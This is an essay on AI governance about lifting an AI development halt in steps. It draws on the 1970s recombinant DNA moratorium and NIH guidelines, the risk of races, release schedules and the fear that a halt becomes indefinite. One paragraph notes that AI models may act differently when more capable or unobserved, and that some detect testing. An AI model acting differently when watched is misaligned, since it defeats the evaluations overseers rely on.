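Biologists have already ended a halt in steps. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA: those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked researchers to think carefully before inserting other animal DNA into bacteria. Researchers complied, though nobody had the power to force them.

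In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that matched the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory with good working practices to a sealed one with airlocks. For the riskier experiments, they also required weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside the laboratory. They still banned a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning the genes for powerful toxins.

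Over the next few years researchers found little sign of the dangers they had feared, and the NIH lowered the required containment in several revisions. By the early 1980s most common experiments needed only ordinary precautions. The NIH tied the limits to the estimated danger of each experiment rather than to a date, and researchers could gather much of the evidence for loosening them while they were still in force.

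Several things made a race less likely than it would be after an AI halt. Very little had accumulated, since the moratorium lasted only seven months and a laboratory needed enzymes, bacteria and a bench rather than a data centre. Being first brought scientific credit, but it did not speed up the next discovery the way a better AI model might. Much of the field also depended on one funder that could withdraw its grants.

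Researchers did start racing once there was money to be made. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco working on the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it, and later destroyed the results and repeated the work. The next year the company Genentech, racing two university groups, got bacteria to make human insulin from a chemically synthesized gene, which the guidelines did not cover. Both episodes suggest graded rules can hold while competitors look for gaps in them, provided the gaps are not very dangerous.

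The comparison is weakest on what tests can show. Biologists could test a weakened bacterium and reasonably predict how it would behave in the next experiment. An AI model that behaves well in tests might behave differently when it is more capable or has more freedom, and some models can already detect when someone is testing them.

### Small races and late jumps

Each step in a schedule is a small expiry on a known date, so developers would prepare for it as they would for the end of the whole halt. They would have less to gain, though. While the overhang is large, every major developer has far more chips than the cap allows it to use, so they would all reach each new limit within days or weeks of one another. In the two-developer game described earlier, preparing costs 2 and raises a developer's chance of leading by 40 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if leading is worth more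 than 5. The game assumed 10. Steps that cut the value of leading by more than half would therefore remove the incentive to prepare, if preparing cost the same each time. But one set of preparations would serve for many steps, so the incentive would shrink without disappearing.

The order of the steps matters as well. The table compares three ways to release the same 53-fold overhang over four years, in steps of capability per year:

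| Year of relaxation | Even schedule | Early loosening | Late loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

Late loosening packs the whole jump into the last year, at three times the old pace and with the most capable models. The Iran deal had a similar flaw, since its large steps came late. Officials will still be tempted by late loosening, because it puts off the difficult decisions and looks cautious for three years. Early loosening fits the AI Futures Project's view that progress should be slowest at the end, but it makes sense only if the models at the start are still some distance from the dangerous ones. If the halt began just short of the dangerous level, early loosening would take developers quickly past it, and the even schedule would be safer.

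### Rivals outside the agreement

A schedule for lifting the limits binds only those who accept it. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most before China caught up, and could then speed up again to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American halt. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years, until the next closest developer caught up.

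Lifting the limits over four years would take longer than any of these periods, and fourteen years is far longer. A slow schedule therefore requires every serious competitor to join the agreement. A country acting alone could manage a schedule of about a year. If it promised to speed up when a rival came close, the rival would in effect set the pace.

American companies would still gain something by slowing down alone. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer secrets to steal. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are so poorly protected against spies that China might get superhuman AI soon after they built it. If they improved their security while they slowed down, their lead when they reached superhuman AI might be larger.

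### A halt that nobody dares to lift

The overhang can also become a reason never to end a halt, as Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate on pausing AI. People would know that capabilities might jump when the halt ended, and the jump would grow with every year of waiting. After a few years, governments might repeatedly extend the halt or loosen it only very slowly. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years and had no predictable end.

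He sorts past moratoriums into those that people soon lifted, such as the one on recombinant DNA, and those that became lasting bans, such as the restrictions on human cloning. In 2011, Germany shut down some of its nuclear reactors for what its government said would be three months, but the shutdown became part of a permanent phase-out. He expects AI to follow the second pattern, partly because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. He doubts that developers could supply such proof within decades if regulators demanded it.

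Under the step formula, if the cap rises 20-fold a year, each extra year of a strict halt adds about 16 months to the relaxation that has to follow, and each extra year of a halt on only the largest runs adds about two years. A government could therefore become trapped, because each time it postpones the first step, the schedule it faces gets longer and more frightening.

Such a halt would also become harder to enforce. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even a ban that made chips ten times as expensive might lose its effect within a decade. He thinks an indefinite halt would eventually need something like a global police state and would deprive people of the wealth and medical progress that advanced AI might bring. Scher and colleagues accept a halt of decades because they think the alternative is probably extinction. Someone who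 shares their estimate of the danger will worry much less about Barnett's scenario.

Limits on chips and research make the trap less severe, because releasing a small overhang is less frightening. Starting the steps early also helps. A first step of 2.1-fold is smaller than the jump after a six-month halt, and it is easier to approve than ending the whole halt. If it goes well, officials have some evidence to justify the next step.

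Whoever writes the schedule must also decide what happens if regulators do nothing. If every step requires a finding that it is safe, a nervous or deadlocked regulator leaves the halt in place, as Barnett fears. The alternative is for each step to take effect on its date unless regulators find a specific danger, but then the halt ends by default, even if nobody has learned to detect the danger. A schedule could let the small early steps take effect by default and require a safety finding for the later ones, where mistakes would do more harm, although the halt would also be most likely to get stuck at those later steps.
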